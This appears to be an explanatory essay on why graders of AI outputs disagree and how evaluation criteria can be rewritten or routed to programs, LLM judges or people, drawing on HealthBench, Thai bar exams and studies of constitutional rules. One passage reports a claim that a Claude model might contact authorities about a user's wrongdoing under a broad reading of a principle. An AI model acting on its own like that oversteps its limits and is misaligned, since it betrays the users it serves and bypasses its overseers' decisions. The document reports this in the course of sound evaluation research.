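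Kappa can be low even for a clear criterion, because it depends on a handful of verdicts when nearly every response meets the criterion. Suppose two people check 100 answers against a word limit, and each fails two. If they fail the same two, kappa is 1. If only one of the failed answers is the same, they agree on 98 answers, but kappa falls to 0.49. If none are the same, they agree on 96, and kappa is slightly below zero. A couple of counting mistakes can therefore give a word limit as low a kappa as a subjective criterion. If both people pass all 100 answers, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

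The developer can deal with this by adding responses that clearly fail, which usually raises kappa even though the criterion and the graders stay the same. Comparing the kappas of two criteria is therefore unsafe unless graders passed similar shares of the responses on both.

*Krippendorff's alpha* uses disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

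The expected disagreement is the amount that would result from pairing all the verdicts at random, regardless of which responses they belonged to. For the managers, alpha comes to 0.23 and 0.72, almost the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of graders, even if some skip cases, and with scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts. For scores, researchers commonly square each difference, so a 1 and an 8 count as 49 times as much disagreement as a 7 and an 8. A few widely separated scores can then determine most of the result.

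### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests language models on health conversations using criteria that physicians wrote. It also includes verdicts from physicians who applied some of the criteria themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. These verdicts cover 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response in one conversation.

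The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since most cases had two graders, a pair of physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time. But 77% of all verdicts were passes, so two physicians would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36.

#### Where the variation comes from

If we write each pass as 1 and each fail as 0, the verdicts have a *variance*, a number that measures how much they differ from one another. Borgohain and Mariathas divided it into three parts:

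| Source | Share of the variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| The physician | 2.4% |
| Everything else (the residual) | 81.8% |

The criterion's share of the variance reflects how much more often responses met some criteria than others, not disagreement among physicians. If 95% of responses met one criterion and 40% met another, differences between criteria would explain some of the variance even if physicians agreed on every case.

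The physician's share measures how much graders differed in overall strictness, which was very little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven unusual physicians, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing a few harsh or lenient graders would therefore make almost no difference.

They go too far in interpreting the whole residual as noise in the physicians' judgment. Their model has terms for the criterion and the physician, but not for the case. Suppose one response tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and two physicians both pass the first and fail the second. The physicians agree completely, but the difference between the two responses still adds to the residual.

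The split rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from disagreement. When two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, the average variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case makes up about 60% of it, far more than the criterion or the physician explains.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked at which cases divided the physicians. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. The split rate ranged by topic from 19.2% for criteria on expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria on seeking more context. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A program using simple features such as response length predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance.

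Three language models sorted the criteria into factual, procedural and *normative* (calling for a value judgment). Physicians split more often on criteria with more normative wording, but this explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. The sorting was also inconsistent, with one model labeling 91% of the criteria normative and another 71%. The models' labels matched 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65%, so their chance-corrected agreement was (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.43.

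All 34 criteria concern the quality of medical answers, and most are normative, so these results don't show that wording hardly matters in general. If the set had also included word limits and required file formats, differences between criteria would almost certainly have explained more of the disagreement.

#### Middling responses

Physicians agreed most about clearly good or bad responses and split most often on those in between, as one would expect of borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the average share of physicians' verdicts that were passes. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where this average was above 94%, and on 38.5% of cases where it was below 50%, a group that includes middling responses as well as bad ones.

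Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. An average of 100% is possible only if every physician passed the response, so nobody disagreed. An average near 50% allows much more disagreement. To reduce this effect, Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated quality without the case whose disagreement they were trying to predict. The pattern remained, but the share of variation it explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

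#### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest finding concerns the patients' questions. For 711 of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether there was any uncertainty and, if so, what kind. A patient might ask, "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" without saying which tablets, and naming them could settle the matter. If a patient asks about a treatment on which good studies conflict, more detail from the patient would not help.

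| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The *odds* of a split are the chance that physicians split divided by the chance that they don't. The odds are 0.28 / 0.72, or 0.39, when context is missing or the phrasing is ambiguous, and 0.132 / 0.868, or 0.15, when there is no uncertainty. They are 2.55 times as high in the first case, although physicians split only about twice as often.

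Medical uncertainty made no difference. A physician who doesn't know which treatment is better can still understand what the criterion requires and see whether a response admits that the evidence is divided. The estimate of 1.01 is fairly uncertain, though, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.25.

When context is missing, one physician may assume that the tablets are blood thinners and fail a relaxed answer, while another assumes that they are vitamins and passes it. Naming the tablets might well lead them to agree. But the comparison doesn't prove this, since conversations with missing context may differ from the rest in other ways, including which criteria the physicians applied to them. Together, the categories in the table explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Vague criteria may account for some of the rest.

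#### What two graders can't show

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, and no physician graded the same case twice. This makes it impossible to tell vagueness from carelessness. Two very different stories would produce almost the same split rate:

- No case is doubtful, but each physician carelessly gives the wrong verdict 13% of the time. Two physicians then split on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of cases.
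- Nobody is careless, but 45% of cases are so doubtful that half of all physicians would pass them and half would fail them. Two physicians then split on half of those, or 22.5% of all cases.

In the second story, twice as many cases are doubtful as the split rate suggests, because two physicians will often agree on a doubtful case by chance. With five graders per case, a developer could begin to tell the stories apart, because careless mistakes would produce mostly 4–1 splits, while evenly doubtful cases would more often produce 3–2 splits.

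Showing physicians the same case again some weeks later would also help. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, abnormal cells that are hard to classify, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If two physicians each repeat their verdicts and still disagree with each other, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. If a physician's verdict changes, the cause is less clear, because even a careful physician may be unsure about a borderline case and decide it differently on another day.

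### Three examiners and one missing citation

Disagreement is easier to understand when graders give reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three trained examiners grade the same 15 essays from a mock version of Thailand's bar exam. All three had the question, the model answer and the Bar Council's official grading rules. Under these rules, an essay that reaches the right conclusion gets a score that depends on its reasoning:

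| Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

One question was whether a company had to pay for goods a director had ordered. The model answer relied on section 1023/1 of the code, which protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. Three of the essays reached the right conclusion without naming this section.

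| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |

All three examiners noticed the same facts about the first essay. The conclusion was correct, the candidate had discussed good faith, and the section number was missing. Examiner A thought the missing number made the reasoning unusable. B and C thought the candidate had covered the substance of the section and the reasoning was still good. The official rules don't specify how much an examiner should deduct for a missing citation, so they allow both readings.

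The examiners split the same way on all three essays, which is unlikely to have resulted from carelessness. Alpha for the three examiners was 0.36 over all 15 essays but 0.73 over the other 12. The three disputed essays account for 72% of the squared differences between the examiners' scores, so most of the disagreement came from a question that the Bar Council could answer in one sentence. Someone who saw only the 0.36 might wrongly conclude that the grading rules were unclear throughout.

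The study is small, and the uncertainty range around 0.36 is −0.09 to 0.71. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately didn't let the examiners compare their standards before grading. Examiners who had discussed a few sample essays might have found the gap and settled it themselves.

#### More agreement among language models

Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the same essays and grading rules to 26 LLM judges. The alpha among three of them, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, was 0.77, about twice the examiners' alpha. On the disputed essays, 22 of the 26 judges averaged at least 5, closer to B's and C's scores than to A's. Three were in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano was near A's scores, averaging 2.33.

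Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models converged on the majority's reading, but this is partly a result of where the researchers divided one reading from the other. On the first essay, the three leading judges gave scores of 5.5 to 6 and called the reasoning "acceptable", a category that none of the examiners chose. Their scores were in the middle, though closer to those of B and C. Also, B and C are a majority of only three people, and another panel might have had two examiners who thought like A.

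The study shows a risk in choosing a judge by how closely it agrees with people. A developer who compared the 26 judges with the examiners' average scores would tend to reject one that graded as A did, even though A's reading fits the rules as well as the others do. The developer would then have unknowingly settled how to treat the missing citation.

### Letting graders mark more than one verdict

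Examiner A might have accepted that a score of 7 was also defensible, but the form allowed only one score. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study the effects of such forms in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They use *rating indeterminacy* for cases in which a criterion has several valid interpretations, so a grader may consider more than one verdict reasonable. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, lists both ambiguity and vagueness as causes and gives "stereotype" as an example of a poorly defined concept.

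In a *forced choice*, the grader has to pick one verdict. The grader can instead give a *response set*, which includes every verdict that would be reasonable. For a yes-or-no criterion, the response set can be "yes", "no" or both.

A forced choice loses information. Tobia's survey used one, so its split over the canoe couldn't show how sure people were. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, that nobody can recover the response sets from the forced choices alone, even if the graders never make mistakes. One remedy is to add the verdict "maybe" and tell graders to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

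#### How the form can change the choice of judge

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three reasons people's verdicts on the same item differ. People may interpret the criterion differently, they may make mistakes, or they may find two verdicts reasonable and pick different ones when they have to choose. An LLM judge also has to choose, and it may tend to pick a different verdict than people do.

In an example with invented figures, a website wants to choose between two judges for toxic comments. Each judge's percentages are shares of repeated runs on one comment.

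| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Say "toxic" when forced to choose | Accept "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge 1 exactly matches people's ratings of which verdicts on the comment are reasonable. But when forced to choose, people who find both verdicts reasonable pick "toxic" only a fifth of the time, while the judge picks it four fifths of the time. Judge 1 appears to be wrong because it usually picks "toxic" and most people pick "not toxic". Judge 2 matches the forced choices perfectly, although it never rates both verdicts as reasonable.

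If the website removes any comment that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic, it should remove this one, because 70% of people accept that verdict. Judge 1 would lead to the right decision and Judge 2 to the wrong one. If the developer wanted to know only which word people would pick when forced to choose one, they would have reason to prefer Judge 2. The developer therefore has to decide how the verdicts will be used before choosing a judge.

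Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. The gap on a typical task may be much smaller.

In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues used existing ratings of online comments, in which each rater had to choose a single answer. They therefore had to assume how often people who hadn't picked "toxic" would still have accepted it as reasonable. Of the five models they compared, Claude Sonnet 3.5 most often made the same decisions as people when they assumed 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when they assumed 30% or more. The ratings weren't enough to determine which assumption was correct, and therefore which model was the better judge.

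They also simulated graders to see how many ratings a developer needs. With one rating per item, decisions about whether to remove an item differed from the whole population's on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. One rating per item on a form that allowed "maybe" worked about as well as three on a form that didn't. However, the simulated graders followed the researchers' assumptions, and real graders might use "maybe" less carefully.

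Response sets let a tired grader mark both verdicts to avoid thinking about a hard case. A grader who is missing a document may also mark both, even though the document would settle the matter. Graders will sometimes disagree about whether a second verdict deserves a mark, because "reasonable" is vague. A developer can reduce these problems by requiring graders who mark both verdicts to give a short reason for each.

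### Agreement and definite answers

Graders may often agree even if the criterion doesn't have a definite answer in every case. Suppose a senior examiner trains two new ones to fail every essay that doesn't name the decisive section. They will agree on all three disputed essays, but the official rules still won't cover missing citations. Language models that learned from similar text may also share habits, so the high alpha of the LLM judges in the Thai study is weak evidence about what the rules require. Graders can also agree because the cases are easy, as may have happened when Shergadwala's LLM judges graded tone.

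Graders can disagree even when a criterion has a definite answer. Suppose a criterion requires a 300-page contract to use the word "liability" exactly 40 times. Two people who count by hand may well get 39 and 41, although a text search would find the correct verdict in a second. Mathematicians may disagree for months about whether a long proof contains an error, although each step either follows or doesn't.

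A developer can learn more by trying to resolve a disagreement among graders than by measuring it. Graders can settle their disagreement about the contract by using the search function, and naming the tablets may settle the one about ibuprofen. More evidence of this kind wouldn't have helped the three bar examiners, who already had the same documents and had noticed the same omission. When competent graders agree on every relevant fact and still give different verdicts, the most likely explanation is that the wording leaves the case open.

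Discussion can also remove a disagreement, but this doesn't always show that the instruction can be checked objectively. Examiner A might persuade the others by pointing to a sentence in the official rules that they had overlooked, in which case the rules already settled the question. Or B and C might give way because A is more senior, in which case a different group of examiners would disagree on the same point. If the examiners write down their reasons before they talk, the developer can see which of these happened.

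## Rewriting criteria that graders read differently

The Thai Bar Council could resolve most of the disagreement among its examiners by adding one sentence about missing section numbers, but it would first have to decide whose reading to adopt. Developers with dozens of criteria can have a language model both find and rewrite the wording that graders read differently. Graders may then agree much more often, though possibly on something the original writer didn't ask for.

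### Fifty-six rules for a chatbot

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly on a list of written principles, which it calls a constitution. In one step of this training, a language model compares two responses and picks the one that better follows a principle. Training then rewards Claude for responses like the chosen ones, so the outcome depends on how that model interprets the principle.

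He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested how much such readings differ. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. For example, a principle to choose the response that "most supports and encourages" freedom, equality and brotherhood became a rule that the response "must support and encourage" them. Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) then judged, yes or no, whether chatbot responses complied with each rule. The responses were drawn from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots.

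To measure disagreement, He and colleagues use *entropy*, a quantity from information theory. If a share p of the models says yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. If three models say yes and two say no, p is 0.6 and

H = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971.

A 4–1 split gives 0.722, so the first dissenter raises the entropy far more than the next one does.

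For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about a rule that the response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection from discrimination. The average entropy of their judgments on this rule was 0.81, higher than if they had split 4–1 every time.

Vague words may explain only part of the disagreement. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe. One model may fail the response because it doesn't mention equality, while another passes it because it doesn't deny equality. Both may understand "equality" the same way and disagree only about whether a response has to affirm the right to equality or just not deny it. The rule's writer could settle this ambiguity. The models couldn't answer "not applicable", so conversations unrelated to a rule may have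 caused a lot of the disagreement.

Turning the principles into rules may also have made them harder to apply. Under Anthropic's original wording, a grader only has to choose between two responses, which is easy if one of them defends discrimination. But if both are soup recipes, choosing between them is no easier than deciding whether one of them follows a rule.

### Prescribing a method of interpretation

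Judges can also read the same statute differently, and one remedy is for them to use the same method of interpretation. He and colleagues adapted 12 methods from *Reading Law*, a book on legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One method keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words. Another considers what the rule's designer wanted to achieve, much as Fuller did with the truck on its pedestal. The other ten are more specific, such as "negative implication", under which a rule that lists some things excludes whatever it doesn't list, and "surplus meaning", under which every word must add meaning.

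He and colleagues took the five rules with the most disagreement, gave all five models the same method, and had them judge 5,000 conversations. They repeated this for each method. The average entropies were:

| The response must... | No method | Ordinary meaning | Purpose | Best of the 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
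| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| be flexible and clearly prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

At least one method reduced disagreement on each rule, but no method was best for all five. Interpreting a rule by its purpose worked better than keeping to its wording on the first three rules and worse on the last two. A developer would therefore have to test the methods on each rule.

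Some of the improvement may come from a warning that many rules contain ambiguities, rather than from the methods. The prompts that named a method included this warning, but the ordinary prompt didn't. Testing a prompt with the warning but no method would have shown how much the warning helped by itself.

Leaving the method open isn't neutral either, because the models mostly leaned towards broad readings when not told how to read a rule. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post on the same work, Nadeem, He and colleagues discuss a principle in Anthropic's constitution that favours responses "less risky for humanity in the long run". Anthropic had reported that a Claude model might contact the authorities about a user's serious wrongdoing. Nadeem and colleagues suggest that a model could see this as a way to follow the principle, though they acknowledge that a causal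 link is difficult to draw.

### Rewording the rules

The other remedy is to change the text of the rule. For this experiment, He and colleagues replaced the five models with one, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each conversation 12 times, once with each method. They then calculated the entropy of the 12 verdicts. A smaller model rewrote the five rules with the highest entropy on this measure, and training gave it the reward

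0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance).

The edit distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many characters differ from the original rule. These were the selected versions, with their average entropies on 5,000 conversations that hadn't been part of the training:

| Original: the response must... | Reworded: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
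| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
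| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | "not contain any content that violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |

If one of 12 verdicts differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.414. The original rule about threats to humanity therefore produced about as much disagreement as one dissent in every conversation. The new rule produced as much as one dissent in 8% of conversations.

The same model supplied the rewards and took the final test, so these figures don't show whether different models would also agree more often. The new wording doesn't look more precise either. "Global risks" is no more clearly defined than "threats to humanity", and somebody still has to decide what it means to prioritise an action.

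Disagreement can fall without the rule becoming more precise if nearly every response gets the same verdict. A soup recipe doesn't prioritise actions that reduce global risks, so all 12 readings might agree that it fails, but a rule that fails most harmless responses is useless. Entropy would be just as low for a rule that perfectly separated good responses from bad ones. Krippendorff's alpha would give less weight to this kind of agreement.

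#### A silent response

The torture rule shows how rewording can reverse a verdict. Read literally, the original requires every response to "discourage and oppose" torture, so one that never mentions the subject fails. The same response passes the new rule because it doesn't "promote or condone" torture. (One passage in the paper has the two versions the wrong way round.)

The new rule gives a more sensible verdict on the soup recipe. The change matters more for a response that describes torture in medieval courts in detail and never criticises it. The new rule is better if the writer only wanted to stop the model from defending torture, but it no longer requires such answers to condemn torture, which the writer may have wanted. The entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 whichever the writer wanted.

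He and colleagues had seven people check whether the new rules had kept their meaning. Each person compared the original with the reworded version and scored it 1 if the meaning was mostly the same, −1 if the meaning had changed significantly and 0 if they were unsure. Both reworded rules about humanity averaged 1. The torture rule averaged 0.43, which means four or five people accepted the new version and one or two thought the meaning had changed.

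This check can fail because people comparing two sentences may not think of responses that say nothing about torture. They would be more likely to notice the difference if they graded the answer about medieval courts under both rules.

He et al. also tried a simpler method, in which a model rewrote the rules after seeing a few disputed conversations, with no reward for staying close to the original. The model turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for at least one original, safety-promoting "song or rhyme". Graders can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but six of the seven people asked said the meaning had changed, and the seventh was unsure. He et al. conclude that people need to review reworded rules before anyone uses them.

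### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

A developer who wants valid verdicts also needs to know whether the new wording brings them closer to people's. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five LLM judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into smaller criteria. (For one dataset, the existing criteria stay as they are.)
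2. The judges apply the criteria to a set of practice items and give their reasons.
3. A program calculates how often each pair of judges disagrees about each criterion. A 3–2 split, for example, means that six of the ten pairs disagree.
4. The editor rewrites the most disputed criteria, at most half of them and never more than five per rubric. It sees the judges' reasons, and where possible the new criterion comes with examples that all five judges passed or failed.

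Han and Kim used human verdicts only to evaluate the results, not to choose or rewrite criteria. As a control, they had the same editor rewrite an equal number of the remaining criteria, chosen at random. This helps distinguish gains from finding the disputed criteria from gains due to editing in general.

They tested the procedure on news summaries, answers to health questions from HealthBench, and replies in casual conversations. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha. The measure of the judges' agreement with people differs between datasets, so only figures for the same dataset are comparable.

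| Dataset | Criteria rewritten | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | None | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| | Most disputed | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| | Others (control) | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Health answers | None | 0.375 | 0.681 |
| | Most disputed | 0.362 | 0.659 |
| | Others (control) | 0.359 | 0.665 |
| Conversations | None | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| | Most disputed | 0.685 | 0.735 |
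| | Others (control) | 0.678 | 0.748 |

On the summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised the judges' agreement with each other (alpha) by 0.069, while editing other criteria made almost no difference. The disputed criteria therefore contained wording that the judges read differently. But the judges' agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. The estimated change was −0.007, with a plausible range of −0.037 to +0.021.

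Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its uncertainty range excluded zero. The changes in the other two datasets did not meet this standard. The health dataset was a weak test because the editor rewrote only five of its 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the graded answers.

On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after the editor rewrote the disputed criteria than after it rewrote the others. Each difference could be due to chance, but developers have no reason from these results to expect that getting judges to agree with each other will also get them to agree with people.

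In the bar exam example, an editor who saw only the examiners' scores and reasons could rewrite the criterion to say that a missing section number makes the reasoning unusable, or that it loses two points. Either version would probably make the examiners agree, but the editor couldn't tell from their disagreement which one the Bar Council would choose. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

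A Claude model rewrote the criteria, and three of the five judges were also Claude models, so the new wording may have suited those judges particularly well. Han and Kim also relied on existing human verdicts. These often conflicted in HealthBench, so no judge could have matched them all.

#### Criteria for programs, and a confusing "yes"

Han and Kim had also planned to replace some LLM verdicts with programmatic checks. They offered the editor four programs, which checked for repeated phrases, a cut-off ending, formatting errors and words shared with the source text. The editor couldn't match any of the 75 criteria to one of them. Other programs might be able to check some of the criteria, since these four covered only surface faults. But splitting a quality such as "coherence" into smaller parts may not produce any that a program can count.

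One criterion led to wrong verdicts even though its meaning was clear. A response fails if it asks the user follow-up questions, and the judge answers "true" if the response passes. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting only of questions should fail, then answered "true". GPT-6 Luna also answered "true", without an explanation. A developer can fix such a criterion without changing what it requires, for example by having the judge answer "pass" or "fail".

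### Edits that bring judges closer to people

Some changes to a rubric seem to help. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using school essays and responses to written instructions. People had already graded both with the original rubrics, and only the LLM judges used the edited versions.

Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders rank each pair of responses. Tau is 1 if they rank every pair in the same order, −1 if they rank every pair in the opposite order, and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

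| Task and judge | All criteria in one prompt | One criterion per prompt | One per prompt, with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice in essays, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

For the essays, the last column also includes extra context, so GPT-4o's gain may not come from the examples alone. GPT-4o improved on every essay criterion, though not always significantly, while Llama's results were mixed. The examples made little difference on the instruction task, perhaps because they came from other instructions with other criteria. The example essays answered the same question as the essay being graded, which probably made them easier for the judge to use.

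Sending one criterion at a time had a much larger effect on the instruction task. When the judges received all the criteria together, they tended to answer yes to everything. But a judge that sees only one criterion may misunderstand a word like "partially", as in the chemistry exam. A developer who separates the criteria therefore has to make each one clear by itself, for instance by writing "only partially".

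Huynh and colleagues also found that the judges' overall ratings on the instruction task agreed significantly more with people's ratings when all three human graders had given the same score. Editing the judge's rubric can't remove disagreement among the people whose scores are the standard.

Adding examples seems safer than having a model expand the criteria. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write 2,593 criteria for research reports and tested different ways of presenting them to LLM judges. According to Han and Kim, concrete examples raised agreement with people, while elaborations written by a language model lowered it. Most of the ResearchRubrics team worked at Scale AI, which sells human-made data and so benefits from evidence that people write better criteria.

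Elaborating a criterion risks adding requirements. If a criterion requires an answer about a treatment to mention side effects, a model might expand this to "common, rare and long-term side effects, with their frequencies", and a judge would then fail answers that a doctor would accept. Han and Kim also told their editor to rewrite whole rubrics once without adding anything new. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

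### Dropping criteria

A developer can also remove a criterion that judges can't apply consistently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each criterion a score of

(1 + a) / (2 + t),

where t is the number of responses judged and a is the number on which all the judges agree. With a cut-off of 0.80, a criterion with nine unanimous verdicts out of ten scores 0.83 and stays, while one with eight scores 0.75 and goes. A criterion tested on a single response scores at most 0.67, so it can't stay on so little evidence.

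On a benchmark of legal work, this filter raised Cohen's kappa between the panel's majority verdicts and human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. It did so only by removing some verdicts from the comparison, including many of the hardest ones. Dropping a criterion doesn't correct any verdicts, though the gain looks better than any from Han and Kim's rewriting.

The score also correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well legal criteria matched human verdicts. The panel for this benchmark included people as well as language models. If those people also supplied the human verdicts, part of the agreement was guaranteed. Even after filtering, the LLM judges were more lenient than people, giving positive verdicts 56–63% of the time, compared with 47% for people.

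A criterion that every response passes gets a high agreement score, and the reworded torture rule is probably one of these. Chen and colleagues therefore have a separate step that gives no weight to criteria on which all the chatbots get the same verdict. This makes sense for ranking chatbots, but a developer who wants to be sure that none of them defends torture should keep the criterion.

Dropping disputed criteria can also change what the total score measures. The two judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared disagreed more about critical analysis than about listing things, so a developer who removed disputed criteria from a research rubric would be more likely to lose the ones on analysis. A report could then score well by listing many studies without explaining which of them to believe.

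## Designing a grader for clear and vague criteria

A developer can keep some criteria that graders disagree about. Suppose an online shop's assistant answers complaints under this instruction: "Reply in under 150 words, answer the customer's question, offer a refund if and only if the customer bought the item in the last 30 days, and be considerate." A program can count the words, but competent readers will sometimes disagree about whether a reply is considerate. The shop can keep all four requirements if it gives each one to a suitable grader.

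### Choosing a grader for each part

The shop can work in this order:

1. Split the instruction into parts that a reply can pass or fail separately.
2. For each part, imagine two competent graders who disagree about a reply, and ask what would settle their dispute. It may be the words of the instruction, some further fact, or neither.
3. Send the part to a program, an LLM judge or a person accordingly.
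4. Test the grader on borderline replies before using it.

| Part | What would settle a dispute | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | The words, once the shop has said how to count hyphens | A program |
| Answers the question | A closer reading of the complaint and the reply | An LLM judge that has both |
| Refund if and only if bought in the last 30 days | A fact, the date of purchase | A program for the date, and an LLM judge to find the offer |
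| Considerate | Often neither | An LLM judge for clear cases, and people for the rest |

The refund instruction needs two graders because a program can read the date in a sales record, but a reply can offer a refund in many different ways.

If a fact would settle the dispute, the developer should first try to give the judge that fact. Microsoft (2026) describes the criterion "uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a kit of ready-made code for programmers). A judge with incomplete information about the SDK will apply its own interpretation of "correctly" and may pass code that doesn't work. An expert could settle the matter from the SDK's documentation, so the criterion should describe correct use.

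No document can settle whether some replies to complaints are considerate. Suppose a reply is accurate and brief but begins "As our terms clearly state". Two managers read the whole exchange, and one finds the reply inconsiderate while the other finds it businesslike. The shop can decide whether such wording is acceptable and add that to the criterion, or it can have people judge these replies.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, similarly recommends using programs where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and people sparingly for additional validation. In the shop's procedure, people also decide the cases that checking can't settle.

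### The two-expert test

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. If they wouldn't, the task needs more work.

This test excludes tasks with hidden requirements. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grading program checked only one location. Two experts given only the task description couldn't have known that a script saved elsewhere would fail.

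Applied strictly, the test also excludes any criterion that has borderline cases in practice. It would exclude "Be considerate", and it would also exclude the Thai bar exam's rule on reasoning, because the examiners disagreed about the missing section number.

The test doesn't exclude criteria on which experts agree for a bad reason, such as when they judge an essay's research by the length of its bibliography. Two experts may also agree by chance on a reply that divides experts evenly. They would agree on ten such replies in a row only about once in 1,000 tries, so the test needs several doubtful cases.

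Anthropic doesn't apply the test this strictly. It accepts that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and for such qualities it recommends using LLM judges and frequently comparing their grades with those of experts. It makes sense to apply the test to a criterion and a response together. "Considerate" passes the test for a reply that insults the customer, but may fail it for one that says "As our terms clearly state". The shop can then keep the criterion and have a person grade only the replies for which it fails the test.

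### Testing on borderline cases

Grading programs need tests near the boundary between pass and fail as much as LLM judges do. According to Anthropic, the research organisation METR found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grading program required models to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost credit. A single test response with exactly the stated score would have revealed the fault.

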